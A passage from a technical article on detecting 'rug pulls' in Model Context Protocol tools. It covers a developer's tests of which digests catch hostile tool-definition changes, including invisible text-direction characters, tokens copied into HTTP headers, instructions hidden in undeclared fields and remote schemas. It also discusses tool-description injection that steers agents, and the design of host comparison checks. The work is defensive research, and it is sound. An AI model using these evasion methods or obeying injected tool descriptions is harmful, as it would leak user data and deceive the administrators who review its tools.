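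A changed definition *T′* goes undetected if *C*(*F*(*T′*)) is identical to *C*(*F*(*T*)), or if the two differ but *H* gives both the same digest.

The second case is a collision. For an ordinary edit, the chance that two SHA-256 digests match is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. An attacker who can write both versions has better odds, but a generic search would still take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. The first case requires no such search. If *F* leaves out the description, the vendor can rewrite it repeatedly without changing the digest.

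### A test of twenty policies

jkelly-dev1 measured how much these choices matter. The developer combined four choices of fields with five canonicalisations and ran the resulting 20 policies on 11 changes to a set of five tools. Eight of the changes were hostile, so a digest should catch them. The other three were harmless, so a digest should ignore them.

The four field choices were:

- the name alone;
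- the name and description, which a typical approval dialog shows;
- every field that the official Python kit declares for a tool;
- the whole JSON object as it arrived.

The canonicalisations ranged from none to a combination of sorting keys, resolving references and "text folding". Text folding replaces some characters with simpler equivalents, deletes invisible ones and collapses runs of spaces.

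Each cell below gives the hostile changes caught, out of eight, followed by the false alarms, out of three.

| Fields hashed | Unchanged text | Sorted keys | Sorted keys, folded text | Sorted keys, resolved references | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Name and description | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| All declared fields | 6, 3 | 6, 2 | 5, 1 | 6, 1 | 5, 0 |
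| Whole received object | 7, 3 | 7, 2 | 6, 1 | 7, 1 | 6, 0 |

Hashing only what the approval dialog shows, after folding the text to avoid nuisance alarms, caught one of eight hostile changes and raised no false alarms. An operator could run that policy for months without noticing a problem. Hashing the whole tool-definition object, with sorted keys and resolved references, caught seven of the eight and raised one false alarm.

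The harmless changes were reordered keys, a schema rewritten with `$defs`, and altered whitespace in a description. Sorting keys removed the false alarm from reordering, and resolving references removed the one from `$defs`. Neither step made the digest miss a change it had caught before, whichever fields it covered, so a host has little reason to skip them.

The grid's results are easy to check because the test is deterministic and needs only Python's standard library. They don't provide a detection rate for real servers, because jkelly-dev1 built the cases by hand and acknowledges that a different set of attacks would give different numbers. The sample of harmless changes is particularly small. Under the whole-object policy, a vendor that put a build number in a tool's metadata would trigger an alarm with every build, but the test included no such case. Although the grid is strong evidence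 about which fields a digest covers, it gives little indication of how often a company would have to review harmless updates.

### Folding text loses a detection

Text folding removed the last false alarm, which was about whitespace, but it also made the digest miss a "Trojan source" attack that it had caught before. This attack inserts invisible characters that control text direction, which software normally uses to mix English with Arabic or Hebrew. In a tool description, they can make the text appear on the screen in a different order from the one the model receives. Folding deletes these characters before hashing, so the digest stays the same.

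This attack undermines human review because an administrator who checked the description of `export_records` could read a harmless sentence while the model received a different one.

Folding also protects less against look-alike letters than its users may expect. NFKC, the Unicode procedure that jkelly-dev1 used, leaves the Cyrillic "а" alone because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin "a". It does convert full-width letters, joined letters such as "ﬁ" and non-breaking spaces to their ordinary forms, so an attacker can use those characters to change the model's input without changing the digest. RFC 8785, by Rundgren and colleagues, rules out this kind of conversion by requiring software to preserve strings exactly.

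jkelly-dev1 chose the unfolded policy and accepted the whitespace alarm, while calling the folded one defensible. A host can reduce the nuisance without folding the digest. If it keeps a copy of the approved definition, it can compare the two texts after a mismatch and tell the administrator that only the spacing changed. The copy also shows which field changed.

### Arguments copied into HTTP headers

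Some changes leave the visible description alone and sit inside the input schema. Since July, a server has been able to mark a parameter with `x-mcp-header`. When a client calls the tool over Streamable HTTP, it must then copy that argument into an HTTP header. The ticketing vendor could mark `project_id` like this:

```json
"project_id": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "The project whose tickets to export",
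  "x-mcp-header": "Project"
}
```

A call for the project "atlas" would then carry the header `Mcp-Param-Project: atlas` as well as the argument in the message body.

In Model Context Protocol's example, a database tool marks its `region` parameter so that a load balancer can read the region from the header and choose the right data centre without parsing the message. Clients must support the marker and must discard any tool whose marker breaks the rules, for example with an invalid header name. Server developers should not mark passwords, API keys, tokens or personal data, because network intermediaries can see the headers.

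A hostile server can ignore that advice. In jkelly-dev1's test, a tool also called `export_records` had a parameter named `export_token`, and the change added `"x-mcp-header": "Token"` to that parameter. The tool's name and description stayed the same, so hashing only those two fields missed the change. Hashing the input schema caught it.

jkelly-dev1 considers this the sharpest case in the project because the marker is invisible to the reviewer and never reaches the model, yet a credential ends up where "every proxy on the path can read" it. That exaggerates the exposure somewhat. With HTTPS, only an intermediary that decrypts the traffic can read the headers, and it could read the body too. The server itself receives the token either way. The added risk comes mainly from logs and monitoring systems that keep headers but not message bodies, which is still a bad place for a token.

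Clients must build these headers from the schema they obtained most recently. A host that detects the change therefore has to stop the call. If it only kept showing the model the approved text, its client might still follow the new schema when sending the call.

The marker's effect also depends on the transport, since a client using stdio may ignore it. If an administrator approved a tool over stdio and the company later connected to the same server over HTTP, the client would start copying the argument into a header even though the definition hadn't changed. A host can catch this by comparing the current transport with the `transport` entry in the approval record.

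### Fields that a software kit drops

The policy that hashed every declared field caught six hostile changes, and the one that hashed the whole received object caught seven. The declared-field policy missed an instruction to suppress confirmation prompts, which was in an extra top-level field that the specification doesn't define.

The official Python kit converts each tool into its own `Tool` type and, by default, discards any top-level field that the type doesn't define, without an error. A client that hashes the results of the kit's `list_tools()` will therefore compute a matching digest even if a server has added such a field. jkelly-dev1's client had to use a lower-level function to get the original JSON. The kit can't produce such a field either, so the developer's rogue server wrote its messages by hand, as an attacker could.

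If the host builds the model's prompt from the same converted object that it hashes, the planted instruction never reaches the model and the gap is mostly harmless. The gap becomes dangerous when one program computes the hash and another builds the prompt. For example, a company's security gateway might convert definitions and hash the converted objects, but forward the original JSON to an AI application that uses a different kit, so the gateway would approve text that it had never hashed.

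Hashing converted objects can also cause false alarms. If a later version of the kit added a field that the server was already sending, the digest would change even though the server sent the same bytes. Hashing the JSON as received avoids both problems.

### Schemas stored somewhere else

All 20 policies missed one change. The input schema of a tool called `attach_file` contained a `$ref` to a web address instead of a definition in the same schema. In the test, the document at that address changes but the tool definition stays byte-for-byte identical, so every digest matches.

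A digest can't catch this change, whichever fields it covers and however they are canonicalised, because the information that changed isn't in the definition. jkelly-dev1 included the case to show a limit of the technique, and the project's tests check that the simulated edit leaves the definition unchanged.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol reduces the danger by forbidding software to fetch a network reference automatically. Software may offer fetching as an option, but the option must be off by default and should restrict which hosts it contacts. McBride and Hungerford proposed the ban because a malicious tool definition could otherwise make the host request addresses inside its own network or download enormous files. As a side effect, a host that follows the rule won't pass text from the remote document to the model.

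But the server can still use the edited document to decide which arguments it accepts, so the administrator has approved a tool without knowing its inputs. The specification advises software to reject a schema that fails validation because of an unresolved external reference. jkelly-dev1 suggests refusing to approve such a tool, or fetching the document and storing its digest too. Refusing is simpler, because a host that fetched the document would have to fetch it again before each comparison and would take on the network risks that the ban is meant to prevent.

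A digest can also miss a change to a tool's icon. The icon can be a web address, and the server's operator can replace the image there without changing the tool definition. This problem is milder because the model doesn't need the icon, but a user might recognise a tool by it. Clients can avoid this by accepting only icons embedded in the definition, or by showing none.

### Whether the changes affect a model

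A digest mismatch shows that a definition changed, but not whether the change would alter what an agent does. jkelly-dev1 tested whether five of the hostile changes would do so on two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model received the same task with the approved definitions and with one changed field, with six trials per condition, or 60 calls per model. The developer chose each measure before the run.

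Anthropic's interface accepted only a tool's name, description and input schema, and returned an error for the title, annotations, icons and output schema. OpenAI's interface accepted an undeclared field without an error, so the caller could not tell whether the model received it. jkelly-dev1 therefore tested the three changes outside the accepted fields by adding their text to the description. A host that drops the fields outside the accepted set would keep these changes from the model.

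| Change | What jkelly-dev1 counted | Claude Opus 5, approved → changed | GPT-5.6 Terra, approved → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token marked for an HTTP header | Called `export_records` with the approved arguments | 6 → 5 | 6 → 5 |
| New `callback_url` parameter | Filled in the new parameter | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Destructive tool labelled read-only | Called `send_reply` without stopping to confirm | 0 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
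| Title imitating another tool | Called `export_records` for a simple lookup | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Instruction in an undeclared field | Called a tool other than `ticket_lookup` | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Most of the changes had no measurable effect, which surprised the developer. In the header test, each model departed from the approved call in one trial, which looks like chance.

The `callback_url` row doesn't show how differently the two models behaved. The changed schema added a parameter whose default value was an external address, and it also allowed arguments that the schema didn't list. Claude Opus 5 refused the task in all six trials, with the refusal labelled "cyber". GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool in all six. It never filled in `callback_url`, but it sent a `ticket_id` argument that the approved schema didn't contain. If the two models were equally likely to refuse, a difference this large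 would happen by chance in about one of every 460 such comparisons.

Four further calls traced the refusal to the external address in the default value. Allowing unlisted arguments caused no refusal by itself.

jkelly-dev1 concludes that a host can't rely on a model to notice a dangerous schema change, and the evidence supports that. It takes only one model that proceeds. The developer's other conclusion, that most of these changes deceive the person more than they steer the model, has thinner support. Zero events in six trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 39 per cent, since 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39. Each change had only one task, and both models ran at a low effort setting. The read-only test told the developer nothing about Claude Opus 5, which looked up the ticket first and never reached the decision.

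The test also measured models, not hosts. A host might skip the confirmation dialog for a tool labeled read-only, although under MCP, clients should not trust such labels from untrusted servers. Changing the label would then remove a safeguard regardless of how the model behaved. A false title could also mislead a user reading the dialog. None of the five changes rewrote a description in plain words, the method Invariant Labs used to take over Cursor's agent in the WhatsApp demonstration.

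This was one developer's learning project, and nobody appears to have replicated it. The repository includes the scores but not the raw record of each trial, so an outsider would have to pay for new calls to check the scores. Both companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

### What Vercel and FastMCP hash

Developers can use existing functions instead of writing their own digest code, but these cover fewer fields than the best policy in the grid. Vercel added two such functions in version 7.0.19 of its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. `fingerprintTools` computes a digest for each tool, and `detectToolDrift` compares two sets of digests and lists the tools that were added, removed or changed. The application has to store the approved digests and decide what to do about any differences.

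In the source code displayed by Socket, a software security company, `fingerprintTools` hashes a tool's description, input schema and title. It sorts keys but doesn't resolve references or fold text. If the application's own code generates the description at call time, the function records only that a description exists, on the grounds that the server doesn't control that text.

`detectToolDrift` also reports an unapproved tool as added when its name matches a property that ordinary JavaScript objects inherit, such as `constructor`. A comparison that included inherited properties would find a value under that name even if nobody had approved the tool. Vercel's function checks only the names that the application stored.

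FastMCP's *Tool Fingerprinting* explains how to compute a digest but doesn't provide a finished function. The default recipe hashes the input schema and a key made of the tool's name and version. Developers can add the description, output schema, annotations and metadata. FastMCP leaves the choice to them because different uses, such as a router and an audit log, need different fields. *MCP Drift Detection*, from the documentation of the smaller library ai-tool-guard, describes a digest of only the tool's name and schema.

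jkelly-dev1 didn't test any of these, but their choice of fields determines what they would do with the eight hostile changes. The table compares their default behaviour with the best policy in the grid.

| Change | Vercel | FastMCP recipe and ai-tool-guard | Whole object, references resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different text in the description | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Invisible direction characters in the description | Caught | Missed | Caught |
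| Title imitating another tool | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Token marked for an HTTP header | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| New `callback_url` parameter | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Destructive tool labelled read-only | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Instruction in an undeclared field | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Edit to a remote schema | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Total caught | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

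These results assume that each toolkit passes the input schema to the hashing code unchanged. Vercel's function works on the toolkit's own tool objects, so anything the toolkit dropped when converting them would be missing from the digest.

Vercel's function would have caught the rug pull in the WhatsApp demonstration, but FastMCP's default recipe would have missed it. Adding the description to the recipe would let it catch the rug pull too and raises its total to four. Adding the annotations as well raises the total to five.

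The FastMCP recipe's narrow default makes more sense for its intended users, who run servers and gateways and want to know whether a tool's interface changed between deployments. Its example compares digests after each build, using the server's own code. An honest vendor can catch accidental changes this way, but the test doesn't protect customers from the vendor.

A customer's digest also may not match the vendor's. FastMCP's recipe writes non-English letters in schema text as escape codes, whereas RFC 8785 leaves them as they are, so a parameter description containing "é" produces different digests under the two methods. The recipe also hashes the tool before FastMCP replaces references in the schemas it sends to clients, which it does by default. To publish digests that customers can check, a vendor would have to compute them from the JSON that clients receive and specify the canonical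 form.

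## Checking for changed and newly visible tools at each connection

The three digests in the ticketing company's approval record protect the company only if the host compares them with what the server offers now. The July revision of MCP has no sessions, so "each connection" here means each time the host fetches the tool list, which happens when the application starts, when the saved copy expires, or when the server announces a change.

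### The comparison algorithm

A host, or a gateway in front of it, can make the comparison in seven steps:

1. Authenticate the endpoint. Find the approval record by the configured address or launch command, then check the certificate, login issuer and transport against it. For a local server, check the file digest. A server without a record needs a full approval.
2. Determine the protocol revision and capabilities. Call `server/discover`, or read the reply to `initialize` on an older server, and compare the answer with the record. Hash the server's instructions and compare that digest too.
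3. Choose the baseline, which is the stored set of tool digests for this revision and this user's permissions.
4. Fetch every page of the tool list, starting from the first page and ignoring any cached copy. Keep the definitions where the model can't read them.
5. Compute a digest for each definition, using the fields and canonical form specified in the record.
6. Sort the tools into unchanged, changed, removed and newly visible.
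7. Release only the unchanged definitions to the model, and refuse calls to any other tool.

The sorting step needs only a few lines of code. In this Python version, `approved` and `listed` each map a tool's name to its digest:

```python
def sort_tools(approved, listed):
    unchanged = {n for n in listed if n in approved and listed[n] == approved[n]}
    changed   = {n for n in listed if n in approved and listed[n] != approved[n]}
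    new       = {n for n in listed if n not in approved}
    removed   = {n for n in approved if n not in listed}
    return unchanged, changed, new, removed
```

Suppose the ticketing vendor releases version 4.2.0 overnight. `export_records` gains an optional parameter, and a tool named `delete_ticket` appears. In the morning the host finds that the address, issuer, transport, revision, capabilities and instructions all match the record. It then compares the tools:

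| Tool | Approved digest | Current digest | Group | Released to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` | D1 | D1 | Unchanged | Yes |
| `read_ticket` | D2 | D2 | Unchanged | Yes |
| `export_records` | D3 | D6 | Changed | No |
| `delete_ticket` | None | D7 | Newly visible | No |

The support staff can still search and read tickets. They can't export anything until the administrator has looked at the change to `export_records`:

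```diff
   "properties": {
     "project_id": {
       "type": "string",
       "description": "The project whose tickets to export"
+    },
+    "send_to": {
+      "type": "string",
+      "description": "Email address that receives the file"
     }
   }
```

An honest vendor might add this parameter because customers want their exports by email. But it would also let a manipulated model send a project's whole history to a stranger in one call. The administrator can't determine the vendor's intent from the digest, and may decide that the company doesn't need the feature whatever the intent was.

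If the vendor had renamed `read_ticket` to `get_ticket`, the host would have found one removed tool and one newly visible tool. The host should not carry the old approval over, even if the rest of the definition is identical, because the name is also part of the model's input.

A comparison can miss changed and new tools even when it uses digests. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a guide for security teams, includes a search query that finds changed tools in a gateway's logs. The query reports a tool only if it already has a baseline and the digest of its description has changed. It would report nothing for the ticketing server, because `export_records` changed only in its schema and `delete_ticket` has no baseline.

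The guide recommends putting the check in a gateway, since AI applications don't normally log the definitions they receive. That works for remote servers, but an application doesn't use the network to communicate with a local server it launches on a laptop, so the application has to make the comparison itself.

### Fetching every page

A server may split a long tool list into pages. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) explains that a response includes a `nextCursor` value if more results follow, and the client sends that value back to get the next page. The list ends when `nextCursor` is missing. An empty string is a valid cursor, but many programming languages treat it as false, so a loop that tests only whether the cursor is true would stop too early.

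Cursor made a simpler mistake. In a thread on the company's forum, *MCP: Cursor only registers the first page of a paginated tools/list* (2026), a user reported that the editor showed only 8 of a server's 14 tools. Cursor's staff reproduced the problem and confirmed that the editor never requests the second page, but they could not give a date for a fix.

An application with this bug doesn't expose the model to unchecked tools, because the missing pages don't reach the model. The bug becomes dangerous if a gateway checks only the first page and the application behind it reads them all. It can also cause a false alarm later, because once Cursor starts reading every page, six tools will become newly visible to that user even though the server hasn't changed.

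Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) does not guarantee consistency between the pages of a list, so a client that fetches the list during an update may find duplicates or gaps. jkelly-dev1's client rejects a whole list if a name appears twice or an entry has no name. That rule is sensible, but the host should fetch the list again from the beginning before rejecting it, because an ordinary update could have caused the duplicate.

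The client in the official Python kit caches only the first page of a list, according to the kit's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. A program could therefore combine an old first page with a current second page. Passing `cache_mode="refresh"` when requesting the first page avoids this. A host should also limit how many pages it accepts, since a faulty or hostile server could keep sending cursors forever.

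### A defect in Vercel's allowlist

Even a simple check of whether a tool's name is on the approved list can fail. Vercel's MCP package lets a developer supply schemas for selected tools, and the application should then expose only those tools. Vercel's release notes *@ai-sdk/mcp@1.0.49* describe a defect that let other tools through.

The package checked names with JavaScript's `in` operator, which also finds inherited properties such as `constructor`:

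```js
const approved = { search_tickets: "D1" };

"delete_ticket" in approved;             // false
"constructor" in approved;               // true
Object.hasOwn(approved, "constructor");  // false
```

A server could therefore offer a tool named `constructor`, `toString` or `__proto__` that would pass the filter even though the developer had never listed it. The model could see the tool, and the application would run it. Vercel replaced the operator with `Object.hasOwn`, which finds only names the developer has entered, and made the same fix in an older release line with *@ai-sdk/mcp@0.0.19*.

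A host that compares digests has some protection against this mistake. It would look up `constructor`, find a built-in function where it expected a digest, and treat the tool as changed. But it would still release the tool if its code checked only whether an entry existed. When Vercel added its drift functions in *ai@7.0.19*, it also corrected the lookup of approvals for individual tools.

Vercel found a related defect in a component that displays pages supplied by MCP servers. These pages can request tool calls. According to Vercel's *@ai-sdk/react@4.0.0-canary.175*, if the developer left out the list of allowed tools, the component skipped the check and forwarded every call to the host. It now rejects all these calls if the list is missing. The second half of step 7 is needed partly because withholding a tool's definition from the model doesn't stop calls that come from elsewhere.

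### Why the model must not read an unapproved definition

If a host lets the model read every tool definition and only blocks calls to unapproved tools, the model can't call `delete_ticket` but could still follow instructions in that tool's description. For example, the description might tell the model to put the text of recent tickets into the `query` argument of every search. The host would allow these searches because they call `search_tickets`, whose digest still matches.

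In the WhatsApp demonstration, for example, instructions from one server led the model to misuse another server's tool. This can happen whenever tool definitions from several servers share a prompt, so a new tool on an unimportant server can endanger an important one.

tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (2026) distinguishes between an inventory, which is what a server currently offers, and a grant, which is what the user has authorised. A tool that joins the inventory later isn't part of the grant. The distinction is useful, but a host should apply it to what the model reads as well as to what it calls.

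Some applications keep tool definitions in a search index and show the model only those that match a query. The index should contain only released definitions, because a search could otherwise bring an unapproved description into the conversation. If the model has already read a hostile description, withdrawing the tool doesn't undo the effect on its earlier answers, which remain in the conversation, so starting a new conversation is safer.

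### Harmless reasons for a difference

Most differences probably come from ordinary software work. The same digest mismatch, or the same unfamiliar tool name, can have several harmless causes:

| Cause | What the host sees | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Software upgrade | Changed and new tools, often several at once | A new version number and the vendor's release notes |
| Wider credential scope | New tools, with the others unchanged | The scopes of the old and new access tokens |
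| Another user's permissions | A list that differs from the first user's | The identity of the user behind each list |
| Feature flag, a switch that turns a function on for some customers | A new or changed tool, with no new version number | Usually only the vendor's explanation |
| Different protocol revision | Many changed definitions at once | The revision in the approval record |
| Corrected client | More tools from an unchanged server | The release notes of the AI application |

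A scope is a permission attached to an access token, such as permission to read tickets but not delete them. If the administrator logs in again and grants the host permission to delete tickets, `delete_ticket` may appear without any change to the vendor's software.

The July specification explicitly allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. But Model Context Protocol requires that the list not vary between connections or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection.

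This last rule is new. Earlier revisions let lists vary by connection, so a server could reveal `delete_ticket` only after the model had called another tool. If a host sees different lists on two connections that use the July revision and the same credentials, the server either is breaking the rule or changed its tools between the two fetches. Fetching both lists again should normally show which.

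### One baseline for each revision and permission context

Keeping one baseline per server causes trouble when users have different permissions. Suppose an administrator has approved `delete_ticket` for their own use, but support staff accounts don't allow deletion. If the host replaced the baseline after every login, `delete_ticket` would appear and disappear depending on who logged in last. If the host merged every tool it had seen into the baseline, a support agent mistakenly given deletion rights would get `delete_ticket` without a review.

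The host can avoid both problems by filing baselines under three values: the endpoint, the protocol revision and the permission context. For the ticketing server, the last two might look like this:

```json
"baselines": [
  {
    "protocolRevision": "2026-07-28",
    "context": "support-agent",
    "scopes": ["tickets:export", "tickets:read"],
    "tools": { "search_tickets": "D1", "read_ticket": "D2", "export_records": "D3" }
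  },
  {
    "protocolRevision": "2026-07-28",
    "context": "administrator",
    "scopes": ["tickets:delete", "tickets:export", "tickets:read"],
    "tools": { "search_tickets": "D1", "read_ticket": "D2", "export_records": "D3", "delete_ticket": "D7" }
  }
]
```

The context has to come from a source the host can trust. The Python kit's guide covers the same problem for keeping different users' caches separate. It tells developers to base the separation on a verified credential, such as the user identifier in a validated token, and never on data supplied in the request. A digest of the token would be a poor key, because servers replace tokens often and each replacement would look like a new user.

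The company's support agents can share one baseline if they all have the same role and receive the same list. The host can also store each reviewed definition once, under its digest, and let every baseline refer to it, so the administrator doesn't have to read `search_tickets` once per role. If D7 were approved for administrators and support staff later needed the tool, the administrator would still have to decide whether they should have it, but wouldn't have to read the definition again.

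A baseline also needs to record the protocol revision, because the same tool can produce two digests when a server supports both old and new revisions. For example, the official Python SDK removes fields introduced in July when it answers an older client, so its own client never reuses a cached tool list across protocol versions.

Some hosts can avoid keeping several revisions. The official TypeScript kit lets a developer pin a client to one revision, and the connection then fails if the server doesn't offer it. This suits a company that knows all its servers support the July revision.

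### What to do about each difference

When the host finds a difference, it can block the whole server, withhold one tool, or log the difference. Blocking too much interrupts people's work, and they may turn the check off.

| Difference | Response | Cost in interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| New address, launch command, login issuer or transport | Block the server | All its tools stop until the administrator decides |
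| Fallback to an older revision | Block the server and ask | All its tools stop, sometimes because of a faulty proxy |
| New capability or changed instructions | Withhold the new content and ask | One review, while approved tools keep working |
| Changed tool | Withhold the tool and show a field-level comparison | One review, and tasks that need the tool wait |
| Newly visible tool | Withhold the tool and queue it for review | Almost none, because nobody relies on it yet |
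| Removed tool | Record the removal | No review, but tasks that need the tool fail |
| Repeated or missing tool names | Fetch the list again, then block the server if the fault remains | None if the second list is sound |

Withholding a changed tool disrupts work more than withholding a new one. Staff who export records every morning will notice immediately that `export_records` is gone, whereas a new tool can wait for days without anyone noticing. The field-level comparison shortens the delay because the administrator reads only the parameter that changed instead of the whole definition. It should show invisible characters as codes so that they can't hide a change by reordering the text on the screen.

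Who is asked to approve a tool also matters. If 200 support agents each had to approve the new `export_records`, all 200 would be interrupted, and most of them would have no way to judge the `send_to` parameter. One administrator can decide for all of them, but they would wait longer for the tool.

A removed tool needs no review, but the host should keep its old digest. A tool may disappear when a user's permissions narrow and return when they widen. If it returns with the same definition, the old approval can still apply.

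trackr.live recommends separating changes by version number. If the server's version has moved, the change goes to a queue for re-approval, and if a description has changed under the same version, the security team gets an alert. This would spare the team many routine updates. But the server reports its own version, so an attacker can raise the number to get the quieter treatment, and an honest vendor's feature flag would set off the louder one. The rule is reasonable for deciding how urgently someone should look at the change, provided that the host withholds the tool in both cases.

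The guide also advises excluding servers under development from the alerts, since their developers constantly edit descriptions. According to the guide, alerts from these edits are the most common reason teams switch such checks off in the second month. It gives no figures for this, though the advice is plausible.

mcp-warden stores approved definitions in a signed lock file, and its *rug pull* documentation describes a stricter check that runs whenever a developer proposes a code change. Any difference from the lock file fails the build until someone has reviewed it. This catches an altered local package before it reaches users. A remote server can change between builds, however, so a company that relies on one also needs a check while its application is running.

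Developers can also keep fixed tool definitions in their own code instead of taking them from the server. The model then reads only text that the developer has reviewed, and no new tool can appear. *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* (2025) describes a command-line program that Vercel built to generate these definitions. Vercel's reasons included cost and quality as well as security, since a server's definitions can change without warning even when nobody intends harm. The developer still has to compare the copy with the server from time to time, because calls based on an outdated definition may fail or do something different from what it describes.

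### Change notices

An MCP server can send `notifications/tools/list_changed` to announce that its tool list has changed. The message doesn't identify the tool or describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again to find out.

In the July revision, a client receives these notices only if it asks for them by sending a `subscriptions/listen` request with `toolsListChanged` set to true (Model Context Protocol, *Subscriptions*, 2026). The server replies with the kinds of notice it has agreed to send, then keeps the stream open and sends notices on it as changes occur.

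A notice is a good reason to run the comparison immediately. The absence of one proves nothing, because there are several ways for a change to go unannounced:

- The client may never have opened a stream.
- The server may not support notices for tools, in which case its reply leaves them out of the list of what it will send.
- The stream may have dropped. The official TypeScript kit doesn't reopen one that the application started, according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes*. On stdio, the client must subscribe again after every reconnection, because the server doesn't remember earlier subscriptions.
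- The client may use an older revision. Servers built with the official PHP kit don't send change notices to such clients by themselves, according to the kit's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*.
- The server may simply not send one. The specification recommends notices without requiring them, and a hostile operator has every reason to leave them out.

The TypeScript kit has an option that opens the stream, fetches the new list after each notice and passes it to the developer's function. The comparison belongs in that function, since otherwise the application might give the new definitions to the model unchecked. If the developer later registers another handler for the same notice, the option stops working without an error.

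### Cached lists and the lifetime set by the server

Between notices, a client may reuse a tool list it has already fetched. Under the July revision, every complete response to `tools/list` includes a `ttlMs` value, the number of milliseconds for which the client should treat the list as fresh after receiving it. With a value of 300,000, the client can reuse the list for five minutes before asking again. A notice ends this period early.

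The lifetime is a hint, and the Model Context Protocol allows a server to change its tools before the lifetime ends. The client may fetch the list early if something suggests the tools have changed, such as an unexpected error about a call's parameters.

The accompanying `cacheScope` value controls who may share the list. If it is `private`, a cache may reuse the list only within the same authorisation context. If it is `public`, a shared gateway may give one user's list to everyone. If a server wrongly marks a permission-filtered list as public, a support agent could receive the administrator's list, and `delete_ticket` would look like a new tool. Even when the server allows sharing between users, the Python client doesn't do it unless the developer turns it on.

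These rules let the server influence how often the host checks it. jkelly-dev1 measured the effect with a server that behaved honestly until the client had trusted it and then changed a tool. The client made 12 simulated calls, 30 seconds apart, and the server set a lifetime of 300 seconds. The developer compared three policies:

| Policy | Times the client fetched the list | Calls made while unaware of the change | Calls refused | Time until detection |
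|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour the server's lifetime | 2 | 9 | 2 | 300 seconds |
| Cap the lifetime at 60 seconds | 6 | 1 | 10 | 60 seconds |
| Fetch the list before every call | 12 | 0 | 11 | 30 seconds |

The first call was safe under every policy because the server had not yet changed the tool. When the client reused the tool list for as long as the server allowed, it made the next nine calls using an outdated list. Fetching the list before every call prevented this but required 12 fetches.

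The result follows from arithmetic. If the list stays fresh for *L* seconds and the client makes a call every *s* seconds, a change immediately after the first listing leaves

*n* = ⌈*L* / *s*⌉ − 1

calls exposed, which gives 9 for a lifetime of 300 seconds and 1 for a lifetime of 60. The Python kit limits any lifetime to 24 hours. A server that asked for the maximum could leave 2,879 calls exposed at this pace.

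jkelly-dev1 used real `tools/list` messages but simulated the clock and the calls, so the experiment shows how the rules work and says nothing about how often servers change. It also describes the worst case, since a change at a random moment within the lifetime would expose about half as many calls on average.

Those nine calls were exposed only in the sense that the server may now treat a call differently from what the approved definition led the administrator to expect. The client still held that definition during the calls, so the model would have read the approved text. A long lifetime therefore delays the harm from an attack that works through the description, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

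Checking more often helps most with vendors who update their published tool definitions when their code changes. Even a fresh list doesn't guarantee what code will run on the next call, so it justifies only a limited delay. A host could fetch the list when it starts, after every change notice and immediately before a call to a sensitive tool such as `export_records`. For all other calls, it could reuse a cached list for up to a minute or so. Listing the ticketing server's four tools before every call would add little delay, but listing 400 tools spread over many pages would slow every call.

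The host also needs a rule for failed listings. The specification lets clients keep using an expired list if fetching a new one fails. A hostile server could exploit this by answering tool calls normally while returning an error to every `tools/list` request, which would postpone the comparison indefinitely. The Python client doesn't reuse expired lists after an error. Other hosts should at least stop calling the server's tools after a set limit.

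### An unsettled part of the protocol

The July MCP specification shows the client fetching the tool list again after a change notice, but has no rule on whether the user's earlier approval still covers a tool that has changed.

The Security Interest Group's June charter listed this question as open, under the title "Runtime drift: `list_changed` semantics after approval". It described the topic more broadly as whether changes after approval should count as versioning, grounds for re-approval or security events.

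In late November 2026, the charter still included the topic in the group's scope. By then the group had redefined itself as a first stop that vets security questions and passes them to the responsible group, and it had cut its meetings from every two weeks to once a month. The July revision came out about six weeks after the original charter and did not settle the question, so each host still has to choose its own response.

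## How products and official guidance handle changed tools

ChatGPT stores a copy of the tools that a company's administrator has reviewed and uses it until someone approves an update. OpenAI's API instead accepts whatever tool definitions the server sends at the start of a conversation. MCP allows both designs.

The table compares these two with other arrangements, including Vercel's `mcp-to-ai-sdk`, which copies tool definitions into an application's source code, and Microsoft's draft specification for a gateway between AI agents and MCP servers.

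| Product | What the approval covers | When the product checks again | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, company's own app | A stored copy of the tools and their inputs | When an administrator refreshes the list | The administrator |
| ChatGPT, public plugin | The tool data in one reviewed version | When the developer submits a new version | OpenAI's review |
| OpenAI API | The server's address and, optionally, tool names | Never against an earlier list | The application's developer |
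| `mcp-to-ai-sdk` | Definitions in the application's source code | When a developer generates them again | The developers who review the code |
| Microsoft's gateway draft | Hashes of each tool's description and schema | When a tool registers again, or at a periodic scan | The operator who reads the alerts |
| Cursor since version 1.3 | The server's entry in a configuration file | When that entry changes | The user |

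Most of the information in this section comes from vendors' documentation, which describes how a product should behave, not how well it works. Cursor's failure to read the second page of a tool list and Vercel's leaky allowlist show that the two can differ.

### ChatGPT's stored snapshot

Companies on ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Edu plans can connect their own MCP servers as apps. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, an administrator enters the server's HTTPS address, ChatGPT scans its tools, and the administrator tests the app privately before publishing it to the workspace. On Enterprise and Edu plans, selected members can also connect and test servers, but only administrators and owners can publish them. After the first approval, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs.

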